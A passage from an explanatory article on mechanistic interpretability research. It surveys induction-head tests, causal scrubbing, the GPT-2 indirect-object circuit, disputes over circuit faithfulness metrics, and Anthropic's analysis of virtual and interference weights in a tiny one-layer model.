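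Tree-grams are useful for measuring how much can be predicted from a short window of text, but they are weaker evidence about what happens inside a transformer. Das and colleagues fitted them to text rather than to a particular transformer's predictions. The merges in tree-grams also use trained matrices and small neural layers, so they are much harder to read than a table of counts.

### Testing the induction-head mechanism

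Induction heads supply some of what training-text counts leave out, and there is good evidence that larger models depend on them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and dropped sharply in a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. The models therefore need induction heads for this task, but the experiment doesn't test whether the heads work by the three steps above.

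*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test a hypothesis about a model's mechanism. Researchers first state exactly what each part of the model represents and which inputs it depends on. The test then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true.

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing activations with others that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then measuring how much worse the network performs. Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer yes if either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that one unit represents whether the first number is greater than 3, and that the third number is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the test can replace that unit's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both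 greater than 3. It can also replace activations that depend only on the third number with those from any other input. If the unit instead detects whether the first number is odd, replacing 5 with 8 will change its activation and probably damage the answer. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements at once, working back from the output.

In a companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the team applied causal scrubbing to a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. They identified two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They measured the loss on web text only at positions where the current token was one after which induction tends to help. They didn't check whether it helped in each case, so a good hypothesis also had to account for when the heads use induction.

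The full model's loss on these tokens was 0.160. The loss rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on a different, randomly chosen text. The team scored each hypothesis by the share of this 0.053 difference that it recovered. If the baseline had been uniform guessing instead, even the model with its induction heads running on the wrong text would have scored over 99%.

An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position so far, and copies the value vector from positions where the two match well. According to the standard account of induction, the query and value come straight from the token embeddings, and the key comes from the previous-token head. The team tested each claim separately, then all three together.

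| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Run several first-layer heads without any replacements | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Treat heads that attend to repeated tokens as if they attended only to the current one | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
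| 5. Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account recovered only 35%, leaving a loss of about 0.194. Its weakest claim was that the query comes only from the current token's embedding.

The first refinement helped because first-layer heads often attend to the current token, which changes that token's vector predictably before the second layer. An induction head can learn to work with the changed vector, but the standard account left out this change. The second refinement allowed for matches on more than one token. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier name, which is better evidence for "ley" than a match on "urs" alone.

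The third refinement dealt with heads that attend to every copy of the current token. At one occurrence of "Democratic", for example, such a head attended to all the occurrences so far. The copies have the same embedding, so the result is much the same as attending only to the current one. But using the head's attention pattern from another text would put the weight in the wrong positions. When these heads and the previous-token head ran normally, the score rose to 91%.

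That was the highest score, but it came from a vaguer hypothesis, because the team had stopped making specific claims about those heads. They preferred the fourth version, which scored 86% and described what the repeated-token heads were effectively doing. The fifth version added some cases in which the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a", "an" or certain quotation marks, and at "to" or a full stop. In "I've", the head skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The team knew this version was still partly wrong, because it treated all the unusual cases alike.

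The post concludes that the standard account was "quite incorrect" for these heads. That seems fair about the proposed connections but a little harsh on the basic idea, because the refined versions still find an earlier match and copy what followed. They differ from the standard account in how the model finds the match, which turned out to involve several tokens, several first-layer heads and a number of special cases.

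*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), a later theoretical paper, gives one reason for the inexact matching. Exact matches for long sequences are rare, and simple counting gives zero probability to any continuation that hasn't yet appeared. The paper proves that a two-layer induction circuit can instead give weight to partial matches. The circuit can also add a small constant to every count, a standard fix in n-gram models, by attending to a marker at the start of the text. The proof concerns artificial sequences, so the heads in Redwood's model may not work this way.

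Even with a score of 89%, the induction study's explanation is incomplete. Its hypotheses covered which information reached the heads and by which routes, but mostly not what the heads computed from it. The share recovered was also lower when the team scored the model on all tokens instead of the selected ones.

### False hypotheses that pass

Redwood Research acknowledged that a false or incomplete hypothesis can score well under causal scrubbing. As with faithfulness scores, leaving out a component that makes the right answer less likely improves the predictions, and this could hide the damage from leaving out another component.

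Random replacement can also remove harmful noise. If two noisy signals usually rise and fall together, replacing them separately makes their sum vary less. The model may then perform better even though the hypothesis has missed the connection between them. The test also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. If every capitalised word in a dataset is a name, a detector for capital letters will pass as a detector for names. Redwood suggested letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the score most, so that researchers couldn't get a good score by leaving out something important.

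Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote in the comments that it still seemed the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour researchers had explained. But Shlegeris saw its main contribution as negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. Few others had adopted the method, and Shlegeris thought this was partly because it is awkward to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad, "because they actually are unimpressive". Another commenter replied that researchers had used it with some success on very small models, and that an explanation of how one kind of small network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

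## Circuits for single tasks, and whether they add up

An induction head is a single mechanism that a model can use in many kinds of text. Most circuit research has instead started from one task and looked for every component the model uses to do it. The standard example is the John-and-Mary task, which researchers call indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for this task. Other researchers have since tested that circuit in many ways and got very different scores.

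### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

A person could find the next word of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in three steps: list the names, discard any name that appears twice, and give the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 attention heads.

They generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong name, and it was higher in 99.3% of them. All the results below use this average difference as the score.

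They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what one head sent along one route with that head's output from a matching sentence that had three unrelated names. A large drop in the lead meant the route carried information the task needs. They first found the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the early layers.

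| Class of head | Number | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find the position after the first one and signal a repeat |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 4 | At the last word, pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
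| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues calculated what these heads would output if they attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The induction heads were more surprising, because they normally help to copy whatever followed an earlier match, but here the model uses their output to locate the repeated name.

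The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for where the repeated name first appeared and one for which name it is. By reversing or scrambling each signal separately, the team found that the lead was roughly

lead ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each signal counts as +1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and a random name counts as 0. GPT-2 small therefore relies more on where the repeated name was than on what it was.

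The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" raised how often the model favoured the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding another mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. The team conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

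### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. The lead fell by 0.46, so the circuit had a faithfulness of 87%.

That partial model still contained all twelve MLP layers, which nobody had explained. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. So the 87% measures how well 26 heads can replace all 144 when the MLP layers are left intact.

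Faithfulness was also a poor measure of which circuit was better. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, had a lead within 0.1 of the full model's, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Leaving out the negative name movers probably made up for other losses.

The team therefore added a test of completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, then removing the same heads from both should affect both equally. For every set of heads *K* in the circuit,

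incompleteness = |lead of circuit without *K* − lead of model without *K*|

should be small. Suppose a model has two identical circuits for a task and needs only one. A researcher who finds one of them will measure a faithfulness of 100%. But if the researcher removes that circuit from both, nothing is left of the proposed explanation, while the model still does the task.

The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so the team had to sample. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, and the 13-head circuit did noticeably worse. Both circuits failed when the team searched for the most damaging sets. For the 26-head circuit, the worst set left a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original lead. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team couldn't say why they mattered.

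The minimality test checks for unnecessary heads. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing this one too would make a difference. Every head passed, but removing the weakest changed the lead by only about 1% of its original value. The test is lenient because the team could choose whichever set made the head look most useful.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by removing all three name movers at once. They expected this to ruin the model's performance, but the lead fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the right name, and the negative name movers had become less negative, and one of them even helped. The team suspected that dropout was the cause but didn't test this. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

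Backup heads make it impossible to give each component a fixed share of the credit for a task. Fixed shares would require the damage from removing two components together to equal the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If two components are interchangeable, removing either one does no damage but removing both causes the task to fail, so the separate effects add up to 0% of the joint effect. They add up to 200% when the components depend on each other, because removing either one is enough to make the task fail. Real circuits contain both arrangements, so their separate effects could add up to almost anything.

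Removal tests can also rank components in the wrong order of importance. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the lead fell when each group of heads in the John-and-Mary circuit was removed. The backups scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, although the name movers do most of the copying in the intact model. Philosophers have a similar problem with causes. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, Suzy broke the bottle even though it would have broken without her.

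In both cases, the solution is to stop the backup from responding. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the measurement while holding various later components at their normal values, so that these couldn't compensate for the loss. On average, the name movers then scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

### How the test changes the score

The 87% for the John-and-Mary circuit also depended on details of the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the measurement with different choices. The original team had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole heads. Removing only the connections outside the circuit, which fits their claim better, gave a median score well above 100%. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from individual sentences instead of averages, and when the test ignored which word each head was supposed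 to act on. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

The faithfulness score also depended on whether the leads were averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's leads on two sentences are 1 and 5, while the circuit's are 2 and 4. Averaging the leads first gives a faithfulness of 100%, but averaging the percentages for each sentence, 200% and 80%, gives 140%. The second method also gave much higher scores for the actual circuit. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent.

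Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. The same researchers showed this with tiny transformers compiled from code, so the correct circuit was known. One of them calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The only useful information in one of its connections is each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit needs the connection, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit can do without the connection. Three automatic methods for finding circuits seemed to make mistakes when the researchers compared their results with the zero-ablation answer. All three found the circuit perfectly when their results and the answer were based on the same type of ablation.

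Li and Janson found that the choice of ablation method also affects how good the hand-made circuit looks. They used KL divergence to compare it with circuits from an automatic search. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation (which uses activations from a matching sentence with different names), the search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% lower KL divergence than the hand-made circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one had only 29% lower KL divergence. They conclude that much of the hand-made circuit's apparent error came from misleading replacement values.

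That seems right, but the constants in optimal ablation can, as averages can, give the circuit the information that a name comes next. A small gap then shows only that the circuit can choose between names.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used statistical tests instead of a single score. They tested two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. Besides the John-and-Mary circuit, these were an induction circuit, a "docstring" circuit that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code, and a "greater-than" circuit that completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. There were three strict tests:

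- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half the inputs, within ten percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
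|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| John and Mary | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is a little unfair, because a circuit that always scores very slightly below the model will fail. The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the John-and-Mary circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

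The circuits did better on easier tests. Those for the John-and-Mary and greater-than tasks were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so they clearly captured something real. But for the same two tasks, replacing the activations along every connection in the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. Shi and colleagues attribute this to quirks of the test data. Li and Janson's account of misleading information may also explain it, since replacing everything gives the model consistent signals from another sentence.

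### Where measurement stands now

These disagreements led to a shared benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four tasks: the John-and-Mary task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Every test example comes with a fixed alternative input that supplies the replacement values, so groups can no longer get different scores by choosing their own.

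The benchmark scores methods for finding circuits, rather than individual circuits. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness against their size. Two numbers summarise the curve, where *f* is faithfulness and *k* is the share of the model in the circuit:

circuit performance ratio = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*

circuit–model distance = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

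The performance ratio is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full model, while the distance increases with any difference from the full model. A method whose circuits all had a faithfulness of 0.8 would get a ratio of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2. A second method whose circuits all had a faithfulness of 1.3 would get a ratio of 1.3 and a distance of 0.3, which is a better ratio but a worse distance. The distance is the better measure for explaining a model, since the circuit is meant to match the model.

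Mueller and colleagues got the best results from attribution methods, which estimate each component's effect, usually from gradients, and from mask optimisation, which learns directly which components to keep. One weakness of both summary numbers is that they weight equal ranges of circuit size equally. Half of each number therefore comes from circuits with more than 50% of the model, and only a tenth comes from circuits with less than 10%, which are the ones researchers usually want.

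Vaidyanathan and colleagues (October 2026) give more weight to small circuits. Faithfulness measures what a circuit can support, and they add two measures based on removing it. The kill score is the performance lost when the circuit is removed, as a share of the loss from removing every candidate component. It measures how much the model depends on the circuit. The net score is the kill score minus the average damage to other tasks, and it measures whether the circuit is specific to its task.

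A circuit can score well on faithfulness but badly on kill if backups elsewhere in the model take over. It can also score well on kill but badly on net if it consists of parts the model needs for everything.

They tested several methods on five tasks in each of three models, looking only at attention heads. Their method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads do the most damage when removed together. They compared it with removing heads one at a time and with Matryoshka Attribution, a method that learns which heads preserve performance when the others are removed. The table gives average scores and the lowest net score on any task.

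| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Removing heads one at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

The three methods were almost equal on faithfulness, but Matryoshka Attribution did clearly worse on the other two measures. Another attribution method did almost as well as the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. But its net score was negative on three of the tasks, so its circuits did more damage to other tasks than to their own.

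JuntaLearner's average lead over removing heads one at a time is too small to mean much, especially as the team chose its settings using scores on these tasks. Holding later heads at their normal values, which corrected the ranking of the name movers, lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. Backup heads therefore matter a lot for explaining how the John-and-Mary circuit works, but allowing for them has improved the search for circuits only slightly. JuntaLearner's practical advantage is its speed on larger models. It took about 15 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B, while removing heads one at a time took up to 97 minutes.

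### Joining circuits together

Even a perfect circuit for one task would explain very little of a language model. Researchers hope to find circuits for hundreds of tasks and join them into a partial model that handles ordinary text. The circuits would have to keep working when combined, and each new one would have to add something people understand.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried this in a favourable setting in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols, using ten operations such as copying, reversing, and swapping the first and last symbols. For each operation, they learned which individual activations to keep and replaced the rest with averages. The six circuits for editing a single string all scored above 0.94 out of 1 for matching the full model's probabilities on their own task. Some also worked on related tasks. For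 example, the circuit for repeating a string could also copy one, which makes sense because repeating involves copying.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined circuits with set operations and obtained new ones that could explain behaviour on tasks the original circuits didn't cover. This shows that circuits can sometimes be joined. But the model had learned only the operations under study and sequences of them, and those operations were designed to build on each other, while ordinary language isn't divided up this way.

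Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits made of the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including one for addition and another for remembering which object was in which box. Each of these two circuits did badly on the other task. They then searched for a single circuit, still with 5% of the connections, using an equal mixture of examples from both tasks.

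| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the single-task circuit for that task. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. So one small circuit can handle two unrelated tasks, at least when researchers search for it directly instead of joining two finished circuits.

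The same result means that a faithful circuit may contain several separate mechanisms, even when researchers think they are studying one task. Rai and colleagues checked this by varying the task, for instance by using three people instead of two or changing the sentence structure. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. Both circuits worked on each other's version in only 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found by asking about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. A collection would therefore need many more circuits than tasks, and it is hard to know when a task is fully covered.

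### What happens when circuits overlap

The overlap that Li and Subramani found is more discouraging, and it is the main reason why removing another task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. With one search method, the components shared by two tasks' circuits made up on average 56% of all the components in either circuit, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their components. By the same measure, circuits found for the same task with two different search methods overlapped by only 23%, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

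In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attended to relevant words in every task.

The components unique to each circuit might still do the work specific to its task. Li and Subramani tested this by removing the shared and unique components separately. The results for addition fitted this idea well, since removing its unique components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the shared components reduced performance the most, and removing the unique ones affected other tasks at least as much as the intended one.

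Neuron circuits are specific to their task but vary widely between examples of it. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. But for a typical model and task, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the others, compared with about 80–90% for heads and MLP blocks. Most of the neurons a researcher would need to collect for a task therefore change from one example to the next. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse-autoencoder units were similarly inconsistent.

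Components can be necessary for two tasks without being enough for either, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with those of Rai and colleagues, whose addition circuit was useless for the box task. For example, a shared MLP block might turn words into a form that every later component needs, while different connections do the addition and keep track of the boxes. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies used different models, and one removed whole components while the other removed connections.

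Overlap helps when building a model out of circuits because the combined circuit grows slowly. Two circuits of 100 components that share 72 have only 128 distinct components. But the shared components are mostly whole MLP blocks, and nobody has explained what those do. The first few circuits would bring most of these blocks into the partial model, where each would still do everything it does in the full model. Later circuits would add a few heads at a time. The performance gap might become quite small, but mainly because the partial model had kept so much of the original network.

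Nobody could predict the size of the gap from the separate circuits' scores either, because researchers measure each circuit with the rest of the network ablated, and joining two circuits restores some of those components. The restored components might act as backups or, like the negative name movers, lower the score of the right answer. To find the gap, someone would have to run the combined model on ordinary text and measure its loss, which none of these studies did.

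Li and Subramani suggest that reusing components may help models generalise, so the shared components are worth studying in their own right. If so, it may make more sense to explain these first and then add circuits for particular tasks. Chang and Bergen's idea of starting with a bigram subnetwork is one way to do this, although most of the shared MLP computation would still need explaining.

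## A one-layer model written out as direct connections

Circuits for separate tasks leave out whatever nobody has searched for. The opposite approach is to write out every connection in a model as a direct link between two things people can recognise, then delete the links that don't matter. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic (2026) tried this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

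Their model is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It has four attention heads, an MLP layer of 1,024 neurons, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. After training on about 98 million tokens of English and code, it had a loss of 3.38 nats on new text, compared with 8.32 for uniform guessing. Unlike the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2021, it includes an MLP layer.

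### Virtual weights

Elhage and colleagues call these direct connections virtual weights. Each component reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so multiplying one component's output matrix by a later component's input matrix gives a single number for each pair of endpoints.

The simplest case links the current token to the next one. The model represents the current token "IN" as 256 numbers, and its final matrix has another 256 numbers for each possible next token, such as "E". The virtual weight is the sum of their products:

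weight("IN" → "E") = Σ input_i("IN") × output_i("E")

This is how much "IN" directly raises the logit of "E", and it is the same in every context. Most transformers rescale the residual stream between layers, which would make the effect vary with context, but this model does not.

The MLP layer's neurons tend to be polysemantic, so Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder with 4,096 units, or features, to imitate the layer and used those features as endpoints instead of the neurons. They also treated each of the 1,024 positions in the text as an input, alongside the 4,096 tokens. Multiplying everything out gives six families of weights, whose sizes follow from these numbers.

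| Connection | What one weight describes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input → logit | Effect of the current token or position on a next token's score | 21.0 million |
| Input → feature | Effect of the current token or position on a feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature → logit | Effect of a feature on a next token's score | 16.8 million |
| Input → attention → logit | Effect of an attended token or position on a next token's score, for one head | 83.9 million |
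| Input → attention → feature | Effect of an attended token or position on a feature, for one head | 83.9 million |
| Input × input → attention | How much one token or position increases attention to another, for one head | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the original number of parameters. The extra weights add no new abilities, because they all come from the original matrices and the transcoder.

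The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP layer's output perfectly, so Turner and colleagues added an error term for whatever it missed on each token. Calculating this term requires running the original MLP layer, so the expanded model still depends on that layer. The term has no virtual weights, so the scores below don't measure how much of the layer the transcoder failed to capture.

### Why some connections make no sense

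Training can't set all of the model's virtual weights independently, because the weights for 16.8 million pairs of a current token and a next token are computed from only 2.1 million numbers. Setting some weights to useful values forces others to take values that serve no purpose.

Suppose a model with two dimensions has to learn that each of three tokens tends to repeat. It can represent the tokens as three directions 120° apart. Each token then has a weight of 1 to itself, as intended, but also a weight of −0.5 (the cosine of 120°) to each of the others. These unintended weights are called interference weights.

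Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, deliberately produced interference weights by training a small network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them. When they retrained it from a different random start, the weights the task needed were again clearly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first run. In a more realistic version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so deleting the small ones would not have separated them. Interference was the main reason the Anthropic team had focused on explaining single predictions instead of reading a model's weights as a whole.

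Turner and colleagues considered two definitions of an interference weight. One compares each weight with the value it would ideally have if the model didn't need to compress anything. The other, which they use, counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't make the loss worse, so the weight is either irrelevant or harmful.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in capitals in the title of an academic paper in the training text. After "IN", the correct next token is "E". The current token and position raise the score of "Mrs" more than that of any other token, attention does the same for "ely", and the MLP layer does the same for "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because all three also raise the score of "E" a fair amount.

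The largest token-to-logit weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone reading the largest weights to find out what the model had learned about "IN" would start with a connection that can only make its predictions worse.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues used two scores to identify such weights. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's output probabilities, as a KL divergence in nats:

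effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(*a*)

Here *a* lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and Var_p(*a*) is the variance of those amounts, weighted by the model's output probabilities. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit would change nothing. For a weight *w* that affects only the logit of token *j*, it becomes

effectiveness = ½ *w*² × average of *s*² *p_j* (1 − *p_j*)

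where *s* is how active the source is and *p_j* is the probability of token *j*. Take a weight of 1 from a source with an activity of 1. If the target token has a probability of 20%, the weight's effectiveness on that prediction is 0.08 nats. If the probability is 0.01%, it is only 0.00005 nats. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect when other parts of the model make its target implausible.

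Helpfulness is the average change in loss when a weight is missing:

helpfulness = average of (loss without the weight − loss with it)

A positive value means the weight improves predictions. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. In the example with a probability of 20%, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.86 nats if the target comes next and lowers it by 0.14 nats if another token does. If the model gave the target a probability of 20% every time, the weight would help overall only if the target came next more than about 14% of the time.

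The team calculated the effectiveness of each of the 331 million weights using 537 million tokens of text. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of compute for weights that act through features or attention patterns, so they estimated it for the whole model from random samples.

By these scores, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible endings in capitals.

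The largest weights can be helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they raise the scores of Chinese punctuation and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Sorting by effectiveness can still leave harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones. A feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages has some of its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting moves those down the list, but other harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

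Another feature is active mainly at line breaks in blocks of code. Its largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text, but the feature doesn't track position, because the position input it receives through attention rises as the direct position input falls, and the two add up to a nearly constant amount. Its most effective direct inputs come from line breaks, whose weight is weakly positive, and from other whitespace, whose weights are strongly negative. Attention provides evidence that the text is code, and the negative weights largely cancel that evidence at whitespace other than line breaks. Explaining this one feature, out of 4,096, required comparing several families of weights.

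### Deleting the least effective weights

The team then deleted weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

This worked far better than deleting the smallest weights first. Even with 85% of the weights removed, the model recovered 98.6% of the loss relative to uniform guessing. Uniform guessing is a weak baseline, but the absolute gap was also small, at 0.07 nats. With only 1% of the weights left, about as many as the original model had parameters, performance was much worse.

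The partial model with a gap of 0.07 nats is, like the skip-trigram tables, still far too large for anyone to read and keep in mind. It has 50 million weights, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Checking one weight per second without stopping would take more than a year and a half, and the reader would still have to work out how the weights combine. Each weight does have a clear meaning on its own, such as how much "IN" raises the score of "E", which is real progress over the original matrices.

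Deleted weights may also matter on unusual text, which effectiveness could miss because it is an average over ordinary training text. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think researchers can quite likely ignore these weights when studying whether a model is aligned, but say this idea needs serious scrutiny. A partial model without these weights might match the full model on average but not reproduce its mistakes on adversarial examples.

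### How many weights does the model need?

Deleting weights by effectiveness could have left many useless ones behind, so Turner and colleagues also estimated how many weights are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, removing the weight increased the average loss in 47.6% of cases. Across the whole model, that would be about 158 million helpful weights, or 54 for every original parameter. Many have tiny effects, but the share with effects statistically distinguishable from zero was still in the tens of percent.

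In the sample, 2.43% of the weights provided 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% provided 99%. For the whole model, those shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights, both more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters. The harmful weights are numerous, but their combined harm was only about 8% of the helpful weights' combined benefit, so removing them would make the model only slightly easier to read.

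The 90% figure is less promising than it sounds. The full model's loss is 4.94 nats below that of uniform guessing. If the benefits of separate weights added up to this total, losing 10% of the benefit would raise the loss by about 0.5 nats. Losing 1% would raise it by about 0.05 nats, which is close to the actual increase when only the most effective 15% of weights are kept. This calculation is rough because the effects of removing weights don't simply add up, but it supports the team's suspicion that a better way of scoring individual weights wouldn't make the model much smaller.

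Choosing weights jointly might work better than choosing them one at a time. Suppose one weight wrongly raises the score of "utions" and another lowers it again. The second weight counts as helpful, but a partial model could leave out both and perform just as well. Counting helpful weights individually could therefore overstate how many the model needs.

The toy model provides some evidence for this. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took a close copy of the version with 128 features in 16 dimensions and used their method to learn which components to keep together. The method beat rankings based on weight size or on how strongly pairs of features are active together, and some of the pruned models had a lower loss than the complete one. But the toy model has only 16,384 virtual weights, and the comparison didn't include Turner and colleagues' effectiveness score.

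Drori (2025), in *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, limited the connections during training instead. Drori trained substitutes for the attention and MLP layers of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, together with a mask that switched off most of the virtual weights between them. The error fell as the mask allowed more connections, and many connections made sense. But a large share of the features never became active, and the substitutes still relied on the original model's attention patterns. Drori doubted that the connections gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights between ordinary substitutes.

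Turner and colleagues think the best hope is to find different endpoints for the connections. Some of their transcoder's features still have several meanings, and the attention heads probably do too. Individual tokens may also be too specific. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words and any of 1,000 others can begin the next word. Connecting them directly takes a million weights, but a single intermediate unit for "end of a word" would need only 2,000, one for each token. Drori describes the same problem with features. A later feature might need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others because the substitutes have no feature for "animal".

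Larger models make the problem worse because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, so 10 million features have 100 trillion possible pairs. By 2025, Anthropic was training transcoders with tens of millions of features, and Olah and colleagues worried that it would eventually need billions.

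## Replacing layers with trained, more readable substitutes

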